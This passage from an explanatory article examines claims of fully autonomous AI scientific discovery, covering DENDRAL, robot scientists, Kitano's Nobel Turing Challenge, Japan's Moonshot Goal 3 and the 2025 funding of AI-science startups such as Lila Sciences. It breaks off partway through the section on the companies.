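# Promises of fully autonomous scientific discovery, from the Nobel Turing Challenge to the startups of 2025, and how to score them

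## What it means for a machine to make a discovery on its own

Autonomous scientific discovery is research in which a machine decides what to investigate and carries the work through to a result without human direction. Computer scientists have built programs for parts of this work since the 1960s. More recently, some researchers have proposed dates for automating all of it. In *Nobel Turing Challenge*, the biologist Hiroaki Kitano (2021) called for AI systems that would "win a Nobel Prize by 2050", and companies have since raised large sums to pursue similar goals.

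Nobody has settled what counts as a discovery. Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I*, borrow a definition from computer science, "the generation of novel, interesting, plausible, and intelligible knowledge", and concede that every adjective in it is subjective. They suggest, however, that if a program recovers a known result that was hidden from it, one can reasonably say it has discovered nothing.

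### One research project, step by step

A project to find a better solid electrolyte, the layer that lithium ions cross inside some batteries, begins when somebody chooses that question over others, such as how to make a cheaper electrode. A machine choosing for itself would start from a brief as loose as "improve batteries", read what others had tried, weigh several possible projects against their cost, and commit its budget to one. Discovery programs have mostly started with the question already chosen. *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (Langley, 2024) reviews eight abilities that such programs need, from sorting things into categories to deciding what to measure, and lists problem formulation among the topics it leaves out.

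The next step is a hypothesis, for instance that a mixture of two known lithium compounds will conduct better than either alone. A machine forms one by searching, which requires a set of candidates, a way of producing new ones, and a score for ranking them. The set can be enormous. Coley and his co-authors cite an estimate of 10<sup>60</sup> possible molecules of limited size built from five elements. People therefore usually narrow the search beforehand, by fixing a family of compounds or a range of temperatures, and this contributes to whatever the machine finds.

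Designing the experiment means deciding what proportions to mix the ingredients in, how hot to bake the mixture, how many times to repeat the test and what to compare the results with. A machine doing this would consider the price of each test and pick the one that best separates rival hypotheses or is most likely to reduce its uncertainty.

Running the experiment is the step most people picture. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a night at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, bake them, scan the products with X-rays and, for battery materials, measure how well ions move through them. The lab runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Robots could also do much ordinary laboratory work. Kitano cites an analysis which found that robots already on sale could carry out 86 to 89% of the procedures in more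 than 1,600 papers.

When a rack sticks or a sample spills at the A-Lab, work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026) finds the same weakness across the field, where clogs and contamination that a technician handles routinely can stop an automated platform. A machine that repaired its own faults would have to notice the problem, clear it, and judge which samples were still usable. It would also have to recognise when a mistake was worth investigating. Kitano recounts that the work on electrically conducting plastics that won the 2000 Nobel Prize in Chemistry began when a trainee used far too much of a chemical and a thin film formed. Hideki Shirakawa, who ran the laboratory, noticed the film and followed it up.

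Analysing the data turns raw readings into a statement, for example that an X-ray pattern matches a certain crystal. Interpreting the statement means judging whether it supports the hypothesis, whether an impurity could explain the readings, and whether anyone has made the material before. Software has done the analysis for decades, but a fast laboratory can still go wrong in the interpretation. In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that the lab had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and Sisson reports that a correction followed.

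Before language models, most discovery programs could not write up their results, but writing is now among the easier steps to automate. *The more you automate, the less you see*, a paper on the pitfalls of automated discovery, compares seven systems built on language models and gives three full credit for writing papers. Only one, the first version of The AI Scientist, also gets credit for reviewing them.

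The last step is independent checking, in which someone with no stake in the result repeats the work or tests it another way. The checker can be a person or a machine, but it has to be outside the system that produced the result, because a system that checks itself may repeat its own mistakes.

### Closed loops, and the difference between automation and autonomy

In a closed loop, a system proposes a hypothesis, tests it by experiment, and uses the result to choose the next test. *ChemOS*, a paper on software for running such systems, contrasts this with combinatorial chemistry, where researchers plan all the experiments before the first one starts. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out in a closed loop. An AI scientist is a system meant to carry out research from question to conclusion, with or without its own laboratory. An older name for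 an AI scientist joined to laboratory robots is "robot scientist". *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) uses the term for a machine that generates hypotheses, designs and runs the experiments, interprets the data, and repeats the cycle.

These names don't specify how much the machine decides. Suppose a chemist wants more product from a reaction and gives a robot a range of 60 to 100°C to explore. The robot tries 60, 80 and 100°C and gets yields of 41, 55 and 48%. Its software fits a curve through the three points, finds that the curve peaks at about 83°C, runs the reaction there, and fits the curve again. This is a closed loop in which the software chose 83°C, but the chemist chose the reaction, the temperature range, and yield as the thing to improve. A second robot, given a stock of chemicals and told to find something useful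 against malaria, might work out that the chemist's reaction leads to a toxic product and choose to spend the month on a different reaction.

An automated machine carries out steps that people have specified, while an autonomous one also decides what to do. The first robot is almost entirely automated and chooses only a single number. Coley and colleagues compare a toy slot car, which sets its own speed on a fixed track, with a self-driving car, which has to navigate a city. They add that no precise threshold divides automation from autonomy.

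Much of the confusion in public claims comes from differing definitions of "autonomous". *Autonomous experimental systems in materials science*, a review, applies the word to any set-up in which an algorithm picks the next experiment and robots perform every step. The temperature-tuning robot meets that standard. Kitano withholds the word even from Adam and Eve, the best-known robot scientists, because people had designed the problem and the process in detail. Fox and Martens use a scale that runs from Level 0, where people do everything, through fixed robotic pipelines at Level 2, to closed loops under human goals at Level 4. At Level 5 the machine also forms the hypotheses and interprets the results, which they say systems have managed only in narrow domains. Even Level 5 does not require the machine to choose its own field of study. A company's claim to have a fully autonomous laboratory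 can therefore meet one definition and fall far short of another, so it helps to ask which choices people made.

### From DENDRAL to language-model agents

DENDRAL was the first program to do a recognisable piece of a scientist's reasoning. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and their colleagues began it at Stanford in 1965. Lederberg was working on instruments to look for life on Mars and wanted a way to identify unknown compounds using data from a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) explain the method in *DENDRAL*. An algorithm listed every arrangement of the given atoms that the rules of chemical bonding allow, without repeats. Rules drawn from expert chemists then removed the implausible arrangements. The program predicted how each remaining arrangement would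 break apart and ranked the arrangements by how well the predictions fitted the measured fragments.

Lindsay and colleagues call DENDRAL an "existence proof" that a machine can interpret data and form hypotheses. When they ran about a dozen published analyses through it, the program often found structures that the chemists had not considered, but in all but one case further experiments showed that the chemist had the right answer. Few chemists ever used it. A sister program, Meta-DENDRAL, worked out new rules for how certain steroids fragment, and a chemistry journal published them in 1976, an early case of a program adding to the scientific record. The National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research* concludes that this generation of programs could advise scientists and doctors but never replaced them.

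Other programs re-created past discoveries. Langley's program Bacon changed one variable at a time and looked for combinations of measurements that stayed constant. If a gas fills 2 litres at 1 atmosphere and 1 litre at 2 atmospheres, pressure times volume is 2 both times, suggesting a law. Bacon recovered the ideal gas law and Coulomb's law this way, and a program called Kekada retraced the steps by which Hans Krebs worked out how the body makes urea. These programs tested a theory of discovery on problems whose answers were already known. In *Computer science research on scientific discovery*, Valdes-Perez (1996) urged the field to build programs that take part in current science instead. He counted several small published findings, but could not yet point to a program that had solved a major problem.

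Laboratory robots developed separately. In the 1980s a Japanese hospital built a fully automated system for testing blood, but it was not designed to make discoveries. *Self-driving laboratories in Japan* (Yoshikawa, Asano and colleagues, 2025) counts a 1988 set-up among the country's first self-driving laboratories because its robot chose reaction conditions by the simplex method, which tests a few settings, discards the worst, and tries a new point on the far side of the others. A grant record on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a similar plan by chemists at Purdue University, in which the chemist would set the goals and the machine could choose its next run.

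In 1990, Jan Żytkow and colleagues connected a discovery program called Fahrenheit to a portable electrochemistry laboratory. Fahrenheit ran experiments, found numerical laws in the results and ran more experiments to test them. Kitano calls the robot scientist Adam the first closed-loop discovery system, but by Langley's account Fahrenheit had closed the loop well over a decade earlier, in a simpler domain. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) presented the design behind Adam and used a robot to study the genes that yeast uses to make certain amino acids. The robot's method of choosing experiments was competitive with people's, and it cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Because the task was to reconstruct parts of a pathway that the researchers had already modelled,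 the result shows how well the robot searched but adds little to biological knowledge. New findings about yeast came in 2009.

DENDRAL and Adam each depended on people to encode a narrow subject by hand, which took thousands of hours for DENDRAL's chemistry. Language models removed much of that labour, since they accept problems in ordinary words and have already learned a good deal of the literature. Fox and Martens describe an agent built on GPT-4 that searched documents, wrote code and operated instruments to plan and carry out chemical reactions. Such agents can at least attempt the first and last steps of a project, choosing the question and writing up the results. Many do not use a laboratory. Five of the seven systems in *The more you automate, the less you see* work in computer science, where an experiment is a program to run.

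### Three questions, and a date

Claims of machine discovery tend to combine three questions: who did the work, whether the result is true and new, and how much it matters. It helps to ask them separately, because a good answer to one is no evidence on the other two. Bacon did its own searching and got true answers, but none were new. Meta-DENDRAL's rules were new and good enough for a chemistry journal, but mattered mainly to specialists in one family of steroids. At the A-Lab, robots clearly did the labour, and the dispute was over novelty and evidence.

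Valdes-Perez argues that lacking complete autonomy is no more a devastating criticism of a program than having co-workers is of a scientist. That seems right as a standard for judging research, since a medicine that people and machines find together works just as well. But autonomy does matter when judging a promise of fully autonomous discovery, because it is part of what was promised. Importance is the hardest of the three to assess. Kitano grants that no rigorous method exists for estimating a discovery's significance, and warns that citation counts can reward short-lived popularity.

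All three answers have to be favourable at once, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a company announces that its system has, on its own, made a discovery as important as those that win Nobel science prizes. An outsider might give a 50% chance that the machine made the choices, a 60% chance that the result is true and new if so, and a 5% chance that it is that important if both hold. The chance that the whole announcement is right is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 1.5%.

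A promise of a future discovery can be scored only if it has a deadline and people agree what would count as success. Lindsay and colleagues recall that in its first decade, roughly 1954 to 1964, artificial intelligence produced optimistic forecasts of "imminent" solutions to problems in language, mathematics and management. Machine translation was the famous disappointment. Computers do translate well now, and an enthusiast of 1960 could claim to have been right, because "imminent" sets no deadline. If the promise is instead "by 2050", and success has been defined, anyone can put a probability on it today. At the end of 2050 the event will either have happened or not, and whoever said 80% can be compared with whoever said 5%.

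## What the Nobel Turing Challenge asks for

Kitano has worded the 2050 goal in several ways, and not all of them describe the same event. Anyone judging the promise has to choose which version to use.

### One goal in several wordings

Kitano first set out the goal in 2016, in the *AI Magazine* article *Artificial Intelligence to Win Nobel Prize and Beyond* and in a Japanese companion piece. An English translation of the companion piece appears in a set of suggestions to the Japanese government, *Proposals from Visionary Council*, by Kitano, Kobayashi and colleagues. The goal there is to build, by 2050, an AI whose discoveries match or exceed those that win Nobel Prizes. Kitano had the prizes for medicine and chemistry in mind and wrote mainly about the life sciences, where he thought human readers had reached their limits. Life scientists publish more than a million papers a year. A team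 that wants to map how one signal travels through a cell may have to read hundreds of them, and nobody keeps the finished map up to date. If 997 papers agree on a point and three do not, few people will notice the three or work out whether they are mistakes or discoveries.

The same document contains Kitano's proposal to the Moonshot Research and Development Program, a Japanese government scheme for ambitious long-range research. The target became "Develop an AI system which autonomously makes Nobel-Prize-worthy discoveries by 2050". Kitano explained that he mentioned the Nobel Prize so that anybody would understand how large a discovery he meant. He said the word "autonomously" makes the target harder, because good data analysis or precise machine learning would not be enough. The date was meant to help researchers set milestones, although the proposal didn't include any. Kitano also suggested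 an optional Nobel Turing Challenge, in which the machine would win the prize without anyone finding out that the discoverer was an AI.

In the 2021 paper, Kitano gave that name to the whole project. The mission is now to develop AI scientists "capable of autonomously carrying out research to make major scientific discoveries" and to win a Nobel Prize by 2050. Kitano describes the prize as only a "symbolic target" to illustrate the level of discovery, and says the value lies in machines that make discoveries continuously. Taken literally, though, the mission requires an award, which depends on a committee as well as on the machine. Koichi Takahashi (2026), one of the challenge's organisers, returns in *AIロボット駆動科学とAGI* ("AI robot-driven science and AGI") to the looser goal of AI that autonomously makes Nobel-class discoveries by 2050.

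The fairest reading is therefore that the challenge asks for a Nobel-level discovery, made autonomously by the end of 2050, whether or not it wins the prize. This is more a goal than a forecast, and Kitano gives no probability of reaching it. He compares it with RoboCup, the robot football competition, which aims to beat the human World Cup champions by 2050. Such a challenge can produce enough useful technology to justify its cost even if it misses its target. One RoboCup participant used what he had learned to found Kiva Systems, a warehouse-robot company that Amazon bought for about 80 billion yen.

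### Two goals and a flow of discoveries

Kitano divides the challenge into two goals. The first is an AI scientist that does highly autonomous research and makes discoveries at scale. The second is one that chooses strategically what to study and can explain its discoveries, including their value, the methods and reasoning behind them, and their consequences for society. A machine that met both goals would be almost comparable to a top human scientist.

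Kitano wants a continuous flow of discoveries, some of them at Nobel level. A system that produced only one superb result, in 2049, would not meet this requirement, though it would satisfy most one-line versions of the goal. Kitano does not specify how many discoveries the flow must include, or over how many years. He does not claim that machines would make all major discoveries.

He is more lenient about autonomy than the slogan suggests. His AI scientist may include human experts as components, either to supply specialist knowledge or to command and monitor the rest of the system. People would keep the intellectual property, since they decide to run the system and are responsible for what it does. He writes that even a system left to run freely might never be completely autonomous, because its owners' intentions would still influence it. Requiring a machine that nobody steers would therefore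 set a standard that the challenge's founder doubts is achievable. But the challenge becomes much easier and less interesting if the human components can supply the decisive idea.

Explaining discoveries may also conflict with making them. In the Moonshot proposal, Kitano expects that people will be unable to understand some machine discoveries until someone or something simplifies them. A system could then meet the goal of discovery at scale long before it could explain its best results to a chemist.

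### Asking all the questions

Kitano proposes generating as many hypotheses as possible and testing them. Scientists usually pick the questions that seem most likely to lead to something important, because they have limited time to build a career. Kitano calls this approach value-driven and prefers an exploration-driven one, in which the system looks for discoveries of any size, on the expectation that some will be major. The 2016 companion piece argues that choosing the right question matters less when a machine is "asking all the questions", since the right one must be among them. This approach could also lead to discoveries that people have made by accident. Conducting plastics, for example, came from a mistaken overdose of a chemical, far outside the normal range, and a machine that routinely searched such ranges could reach the same result without the mistake.

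This is hard to reconcile with the goal of strategic choice. The machine also cannot literally test everything. One of Kitano's examples of discovery is Shinya Yamanaka's finding that four genes can turn an adult cell back into a kind of stem cell. Most of the achievement in finding such a set lies in narrowing the candidates to a shortlist. From a shortlist of 24 genes, a machine can form 10,626 sets of four, and at 1,000 experiments a day it would test them all in 11 days. From all of the roughly 20,000 human genes, it can form almost 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> sets, which would take about 18 billion years at the same rate.

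Kitano accepts that the machine's hypotheses need some restriction. He would begin with one kind of hypothesis, about molecular mechanisms: which molecules interact, what a gene does, how a reaction in the cell proceeds. In 2016 he warned that choosing the restriction requires great care, because whoever does so is deciding "what are things which can't happen in this world?"

Kitano organises the testing with a hypothesis dependency tree, a diagram of which ideas rest on which. His example is abstract, with hypotheses labelled h1 to h8. To make it concrete, suppose h1 is that a drug stops tumour cells dividing. The drug might block a growth signal inside the cell (h2), or it might damage the DNA (h3) of cells that cannot repair it (h4). To block the signal, the drug has to bind to a signalling protein (h5) and get into the cell (h6). To damage the DNA, it has to get into the cell (h6) and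 bind to the DNA (h7). The failure to repair would come from a broken gene (h8). A machine working through this tree should test h6 first, because if the drug never enters the cell, both explanations fail and the other tests are unnecessary.

In the full scheme, each point on the tree holds a set of hypotheses. The system works out what data each set requires, gets what it can from databases and runs experiments to get the rest. Some biological processes, such as a cell's abrupt switch from one state to another, depend on the behaviour of a large network, so checking the parts one by one is not enough. For these, the system would have to reconstruct the network and study how it changes over time, which Kitano considers harder.

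### Keeping rival versions of the facts

A machine that builds on published papers will inherit their errors, gaps and fabrications. Kitano therefore wants it to hold several versions of scientific knowledge at once. It would convert the literature into a knowledge graph, a network in which things such as genes and diseases are linked by statements about them. When results conflict, the graph would split into versions that are each internally consistent.

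Suppose one laboratory finds that a protein speeds up a cell's growth and another finds that it slows growth down. The system keeps both findings and assigns each a probability. If a later experiment shows that the protein speeds growth in warm cells and slows it in cold ones, the system merges the two findings. If the experiment shows instead that one laboratory's samples were contaminated, the system drops that laboratory's finding. It also records every test, so that when an assumption changes, the system can re-examine whatever depended on that assumption. On this view, a hypothesis differs from a piece of knowledge only in how much confidence the evidence justifies.

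The number of versions could double with each new dispute. Twenty independent disputes with two sides each allow 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, consistent versions of the facts. A working system would have to discard the unlikely versions or store them more compactly. Discarding versions carries a risk that Kitano was trying to avoid, because the three dissenting papers in a thousand may be right.

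### Why test ideas that look unimportant

The case for exploring dull-looking ideas rests on what Kitano calls the over-the-horizon problem. Some major discoveries become possible only after a series of minor ones, and a scientist who judges each step by its expected importance may give up before reaching the major one. Suppose a laboratory must choose between a project worth 5 points and one that looks worth 1 but opens the way to a discovery worth 100 that nobody can yet foresee. If it always picks the project that looks more valuable, it will choose the first and miss the discovery. Kitano cites the gene-editing method CRISPR–Cas9 as a revolutionary discovery that came from combining seemingly distant areas of basic research.

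This is a good argument for testing some unpromising ideas, but a weaker one for testing all of them, because most minor results lead nowhere. Whether the strategy is practical depends heavily on the price of an experiment. If one test in 10,000 leads to a major discovery, each major discovery costs $1 million at $100 per test and $100 million at $10,000 per test. Kitano grants that an AI scientist will have limited resources, and calls how to sample the possible hypotheses one of the most important research problems.

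### From tool to autonomous system

Kitano expects automation to come first and autonomy later. At the tool stage, scientists give software full instructions for isolated tasks such as classifying images. An early AI scientist combines software that forms hypotheses with robots that carry out complex but predefined work. He places Adam and Eve at this stage. Laboratories then connect their instruments, automate more kinds of experiment and link the separate AI assistants into one system.

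At the semi-autonomous stage, people say what to investigate and the system works out how. Kitano's example of a difficult but reasonable instruction is to find a way to turn one given cell type into another. The system would draw up several protocols, decide which to try first and run the experiments. "Cure cancer" would be too abstract, at least at first.

An autonomous system would also decide what to investigate. It could start from a very broad goal and look for ways to reach it, or build on its own earlier discoveries. Kitano admits that the mechanism for this "is yet to be seen". In the Moonshot proposal he suggests building many AI systems with different research histories, on the theory that curiosity grows out of individual experience. He argues that a single system with access to all information would not lead to a major discovery, but he gives little evidence for this.

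Kitano gives no dates for the stages, but predicts in the 2021 paper that research institutions without AI scientists will no longer be competitive "in the coming decade", which means by about 2031. To score that prediction, somebody would first have to define "competitive" and decide which systems count as AI scientists.

### How far the analogy with Go holds

Kitano expects critics to say that such a search is hopelessly large, and he answers with examples from the history of games. In 1963 the book *Computers and Thought*, co-edited by Feigenbaum of the DENDRAL project, dismissed brute-force computing for all but the most trivial problems. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue used massive computation to beat the world chess champion. AlphaGo later learned the board game Go from records of human play and beat the best players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and beat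 AlphaGo. Kitano compares AlphaGo to a search for hypotheses close to what scientists already know, and AlphaGo Zero to a search of the whole space, including ideas that people would never have considered.

But neither program tried every possible position. Kitano puts the number of possible Go positions at around 10<sup>170</sup>. A computer that had examined a billion positions a second since the Big Bang would have got through about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The Go programs succeeded because they learned which few moves to examine and how to judge the resulting positions. Their success is good evidence that a well-guided search can work, but it provides little evidence that a machine can do without judgement about which questions to ask.

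Kitano concedes that science differs from Go in three ways, but believes researchers can make all three manageable. One difference is that nobody can list every possible hypothesis the way a Go program can list every legal move. Restricting the search to molecular mechanisms gives it limits somewhat like those of a Go board. A Nobel-level result could well lie within those limits, since most discoveries in biology and medicine concern mechanisms. But the restriction excludes discoveries that depend on a new concept, and Kitano himself says it remains to be seen whether massive search can find novel concepts.

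Unreliable data is another difference, and a large search makes it worse. Suppose a machine tests a million hypotheses, of which one in 1,000 is true, with an experiment that detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones. It will report 800 true results and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its discoveries will be real. If it repeats the test on everything that passed, about 20% of the results that pass again will be true, and after a third round about 80%. The two extra rounds add only about 54,000 tests to the original million, so random error takes little extra testing to remove. Repetition does not help with an error that recurs every time, such as a contaminated chemical or a mistaken way of reading the results.

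The cost of experiments is the hardest difference to overcome. Kitano hopes to reduce it with smaller samples, faster instruments and robots. He cites a robotic system that found good conditions for growing retinal cells among 200 million possible combinations. Testing them all at 1,000 a day would have taken almost 550 years. The system used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to pick the most promising next test, so it too is an example of selective search.

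A Go program also gets the result at the end of every game, and from millions of games it can learn to recognise a good position. Science has no such signal when the importance of a result becomes clear only years later, which is a premise of the over-the-horizon argument. The analogy is therefore most convincing where experiments are cheap and the form of the answer is known in advance, and much less convincing for the unforeseeable discoveries that Kitano most wants.

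### When would the challenge be over?

Kitano would consider the challenge "practically achieved" when the Nobel committee is "alerted for any confusion on potential recipients", a test that has little to do with the science. He points to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, whose work people took seriously although nobody had met its author. A developer could likewise invent a scientist, with a researcher's identification number and a list of papers, and let an AI scientist publish under that name.

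He also asks whether a successful machine would pass the Feigenbaum test, a variation on the Turing test. In Turing's version, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. Feigenbaum proposed in 2003 that the judge and the hidden person both be leading scientists in the same field. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, and the computer passes if the judge can't identify it more often than by guessing.

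Neither test requires an important discovery, and a machine could make one without passing either. Four imagined cases show how the results can differ.

| Case | Machine makes a Nobel-level discovery | Machine passes the Feigenbaum test | Committee is confused about the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine discovers the cause of a major disease, and its owners openly describe how | Yes | Not necessarily | Probably not |
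| A machine discusses known chemistry as well as a leading chemist does | No | Yes | No |
| People make a great discovery and publish it under an invented name | No | No | Yes |
| A machine makes a great discovery and passes for a human scientist among experts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most people would regard the case at the top of the table as success, but it could fail Kitano's test. The invented name might pass with no AI involved. If "confusion" is stretched to cover a dispute over which people deserve credit for a machine's work, an ordinary quarrel between developers might be enough to pass. The test is also hard for outsiders to apply, since Nobel nominations stay secret for 50 years.

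The Feigenbaum test also suits this ambition poorly because a machine that knew far more than any person, or answered far faster, would have to hide it to pass. In the 2016 companion piece, Kitano said he aimed to build a system that surpasses people at discovery, and argued that merely matching them would not justify the investment. In 2021 he left open whether an AI scientist would be indistinguishable from a top scientist or would make discoveries in a different pattern. An AI scientist with a different pattern of discovery would fail the test, though it might be more valuable.

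A Nobel Prize for work on AI does not show that the challenge has been met either. Takahashi points to the 2024 chemistry prize, part of which honoured the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, as a symbol of AI's place at the forefront of science. But people chose that problem, built the system to solve it, and received the prize.

### Japan's Moonshot Goal 3

Kitano's proposal had some influence on Japanese government policy, though in a weaker form. Japan's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation set the Moonshot goals in January 2020. Goal 3 concerns AI robots that learn by themselves and act alongside people, and scientific discovery became one of its three strands. In its official English wording, the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3* sets a 2050 target of an automated system of AI robots that would think and act within the natural sciences and that "aims to discover impactful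 scientific principles and solutions". The more modest 2030 target is a system that aims to "support the process of discovery" and works only on specific problems.

*R&D concept of "Realization of AI robots that autonomously learn"* (2020), from the science ministry MEXT, gives an earlier translation with a stronger 2030 target, a system that "aims to discover scientific principles and solutions for specific problems" rather than one that supports the process of discovery. Both versions of the 2030 target and the 2050 target contain the words "aims to", so a robot that tried and failed could arguably satisfy them. None of the targets mentions a Nobel Prize. According to slides from the Cabinet Office (2025), the 2030 target in practice meant generating hypotheses from a large store of expert knowledge, doing work that people cannot, and seeking ways to improve some diseases or make plants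 grow better.

Two projects pursued the science strand, both described in *Moonshot Goal 3*, a page by JST, the agency that manages the research. Kanako Harada of the University of Tokyo led one to develop robots that work with scientists as peers and carry out experiments in difficult settings, such as in hazardous air or at microscopic scale. Yoshitaka Ushiku of the company OMRON SINIC X led the other, which aimed at a world where people and AI together "produce Nobel Prize-level research by 2050". Ushiku's final report, *人と融和して知の創造・越境をするAIロボット*, sets a milestone for 2030 in which AI robots working on researchers' instructions would produce an innovation and a journal or conference would accept the resulting paper. This milestone is clearer and far easier to check than the official target, but it would show limited autonomy because the robots would work on researchers' instructions.

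Yasuo Kuniyoshi's *目標3* ("Goal 3", 2026) reports how outside reviewers graded eight projects on their 2025 milestones. Five received the top grade, S. Of the two science projects, Harada's received an A and Ushiku's received a B. Harada's project had built a closed loop that found candidate substances for helping plants and for growing cells. Such a loop arguably meets the weaker English wording of the 2030 target five years early. The reviewers praised Ushiku's project for a large improvement in the yield of compounds that AI had proposed, but found that the team had not adequately shown how AI would replace or complement a researcher's flashes of insight.

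The council then decided in November 2025 to concentrate Goal 3 on general-purpose humanoid robots, and JST's *Announcing Call for Proposals for Project Managers under Moonshot Goal 3* (2025) recorded the revised research plan on 16 December. The council's draft evaluation, *ムーンショット型研究開発制度５年目評価について（案）（目標３）* (2025), compares the old and new targets. The 2050 science target is unchanged, word for word, but two targets about humanoids replace all the 2030 targets, including the one for science. One calls for a prototype that can complete a series of tasks in a particular workplace with human help and attract private investment, and the other for the foundations of a humanoid that can adapt to any situation. The council cited rapid progress on humanoids in the United States and China, Japan's shortage of workers and its strength in robotics, and kept scientific research only as a use worth exploring.

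The funding went to projects that fit the new targets. By July 2026, Kuniyoshi, who took over as director of Goal 3 in December 2025, had chosen 14 projects from 53 applicants. They cover work such as nursing care, farming, construction and moving house, and none is about scientific discovery. In *Moonshot Goal3 PD's policy*, he had mentioned "scientific experiments" to applicants as one task a robot might attempt, alongside cleaning and assembly. Goal 3 still has an official science target for 2050 but no longer has an intermediate target or a dedicated project leading towards it. Work in the field continues in Japan, where Takahashi directs a programme at the research institute RIKEN that builds AI models for science.

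### The challenge since 2020

The challenge runs mainly through workshops. Takahashi dates the agreement on the goal to a meeting of Japanese, American and British researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London in February 2020. He adds that the challenge influenced the Moonshot goals. The council had set those goals a month before the meeting, so the influence must have come earlier, most likely through Kitano's proposal. The link persisted in 2021, when slides by Mitsuru Ishizuka, an adviser to Goal 3, cited the Nobel Turing Challenge as a reference for Harada's project (*Moonshot目標3（AIロボット）のAI*).

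The fourth workshop took place in Tokyo in February 2024. The programme, OIST's *4th Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop*, includes sessions on biology, materials and robotics, and a keynote from a Google DeepMind researcher on how AI might move from reasoning to experiment. Ross King, who built Adam and Eve, estimated that there were around a hundred such machines worldwide. He said that most were meant to optimise a product rather than improve a scientific theory, and that most had not been conclusively shown to save money or time compared with human scientists. His new system, Genesis, should run 1,000 experimental cycles a day on yeast once fully operational.

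As of May 2026, Takahashi says the workshop series is continuing, with Kitano, King and the computer scientist Yolanda Gil among the organisers. Researchers from Sony, RIKEN, Google DeepMind and the American defence research agency DARPA have taken part. The target date is still 2050.

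## What the companies have promised and raised

While the Nobel Turing Challenge continued through workshops, investors began funding similar ambitions on a much larger scale. In 2025 two American companies, Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs, announced a combined $850 million in funding to build AI scientists with their own laboratories. Neither has named a year by which its machines will make a major discovery.

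A funding round closes when the investors have signed. Until then the company is only in talks, and the terms can change or the deal can collapse. A valuation is the price that investors put on the whole company, either before their money goes in (pre-money) or afterwards (post-money). A high valuation doesn't show that investors expect the company to keep its promise, because it depends on how much the company could be worth as well as on its chance of success. An investor who gave a company a 5% chance of becoming worth $26 billion, and otherwise expected it to be worth nothing, could reasonably accept a valuation of $1.3 billion.

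### Lila Sciences and scientific superintelligence

Lila developed inside Flagship Pioneering, a firm that creates biotechnology companies, and announced its plans on 10 March 2025, when it had $200 million in seed capital. In *Announcing Lila*, its chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn (2025), promised systems that would allow AI models "to conduct every step of the scientific method". He listed early results, including antibodies and materials for capturing carbon, but gave no date for the larger goal.

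Lila calls that goal scientific superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people across the whole scientific method. Von Maltzahn introduced a "scientific superintelligence platform" that Lila already had, but he also described scientific superintelligence as something the company was still trying to build. Lila can sell access to the platform no matter how far away the goal is.

The goal is hard to test because von Maltzahn did not specify which people the AI has to outdo, or on what measure. Suppose Lila's system and a university team both look for a cheaper catalyst. The system finds one in three months for $5 million, and the team finds an equally good one in a year for $1 million. Whether the system outdid the team depends on whether time or money matters more. A fair test would specify the problem, the budget and the human opponents before either side began.

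The phrase "every step" also leaves some doubt about who chooses the research. Von Maltzahn's list of what scientists do starts with dreaming and modelling and ends with interpreting results, and he expected Lila's technology to free human scientists to pursue new breakthroughs. A system could do everything on his list while people decided which problems it worked on.

Lila's staff have described at least one narrower aim that an outsider could check, which is to replace iridium as a catalyst. Iridium is the best catalyst for one of the reactions that split water to make hydrogen, but it is one of the scarcest elements on Earth. John Gregoire, who leads Lila's work in the physical sciences, told the reporter Bianca Giacobone (2026), in *This "Superintelligence Platform" just raised $200m in seed funding*, that replacing it was "a good exemplar problem". Another laboratory could analyse a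 proposed substitute, measure how well it worked, and run it for months to see whether it lasted.

Lila plans to build what it calls AI Science Factories, laboratories in which AI and robots would form hypotheses, run experiments and learn from them "thousands of times over", as von Maltzahn put it in pharmaphorum's *Lila Sciences' $235m first round, and other biofinancings*. The company charges for access to its software and laboratories and takes on whole discovery projects, according to the research firm Sacra's profile *Lila Sciences*. Contrary Research noted that, as of October 2025, Lila had begun to offer access to commercial partners but had not named them. Lila intends to leave clinical trials and large-scale manufacturing to partners, so its promise excludes two of the slowest and most expensive parts of bringing a discovery into use.

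In September 2025 Lila announced another $235 million, the first part of its Series A. Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025) put the valuation at about $1.23 billion. The Axios newsletter *Pro Rata* gave $1.2 billion as the valuation before the new money, which is probably a mistake. That would have made Lila worth more than $1.4 billion with the new money included, but a month later Reuters reported in *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025) that a further $115 million had raised the valuation to only "more than $1.3 billion".

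The October money completed the Series A at $350 million and brought Lila's total funding to $550 million. Goodwin (2025), Lila's law firm, gives the same figures. The investors included Nvidia's venture arm and IQT, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies. In The Pharma Letter's *Lila Sciences closes $350m series A to expand AI science platform* (2025), von Maltzahn named "superhuman scientific performance" first among the things he would spend the money on.

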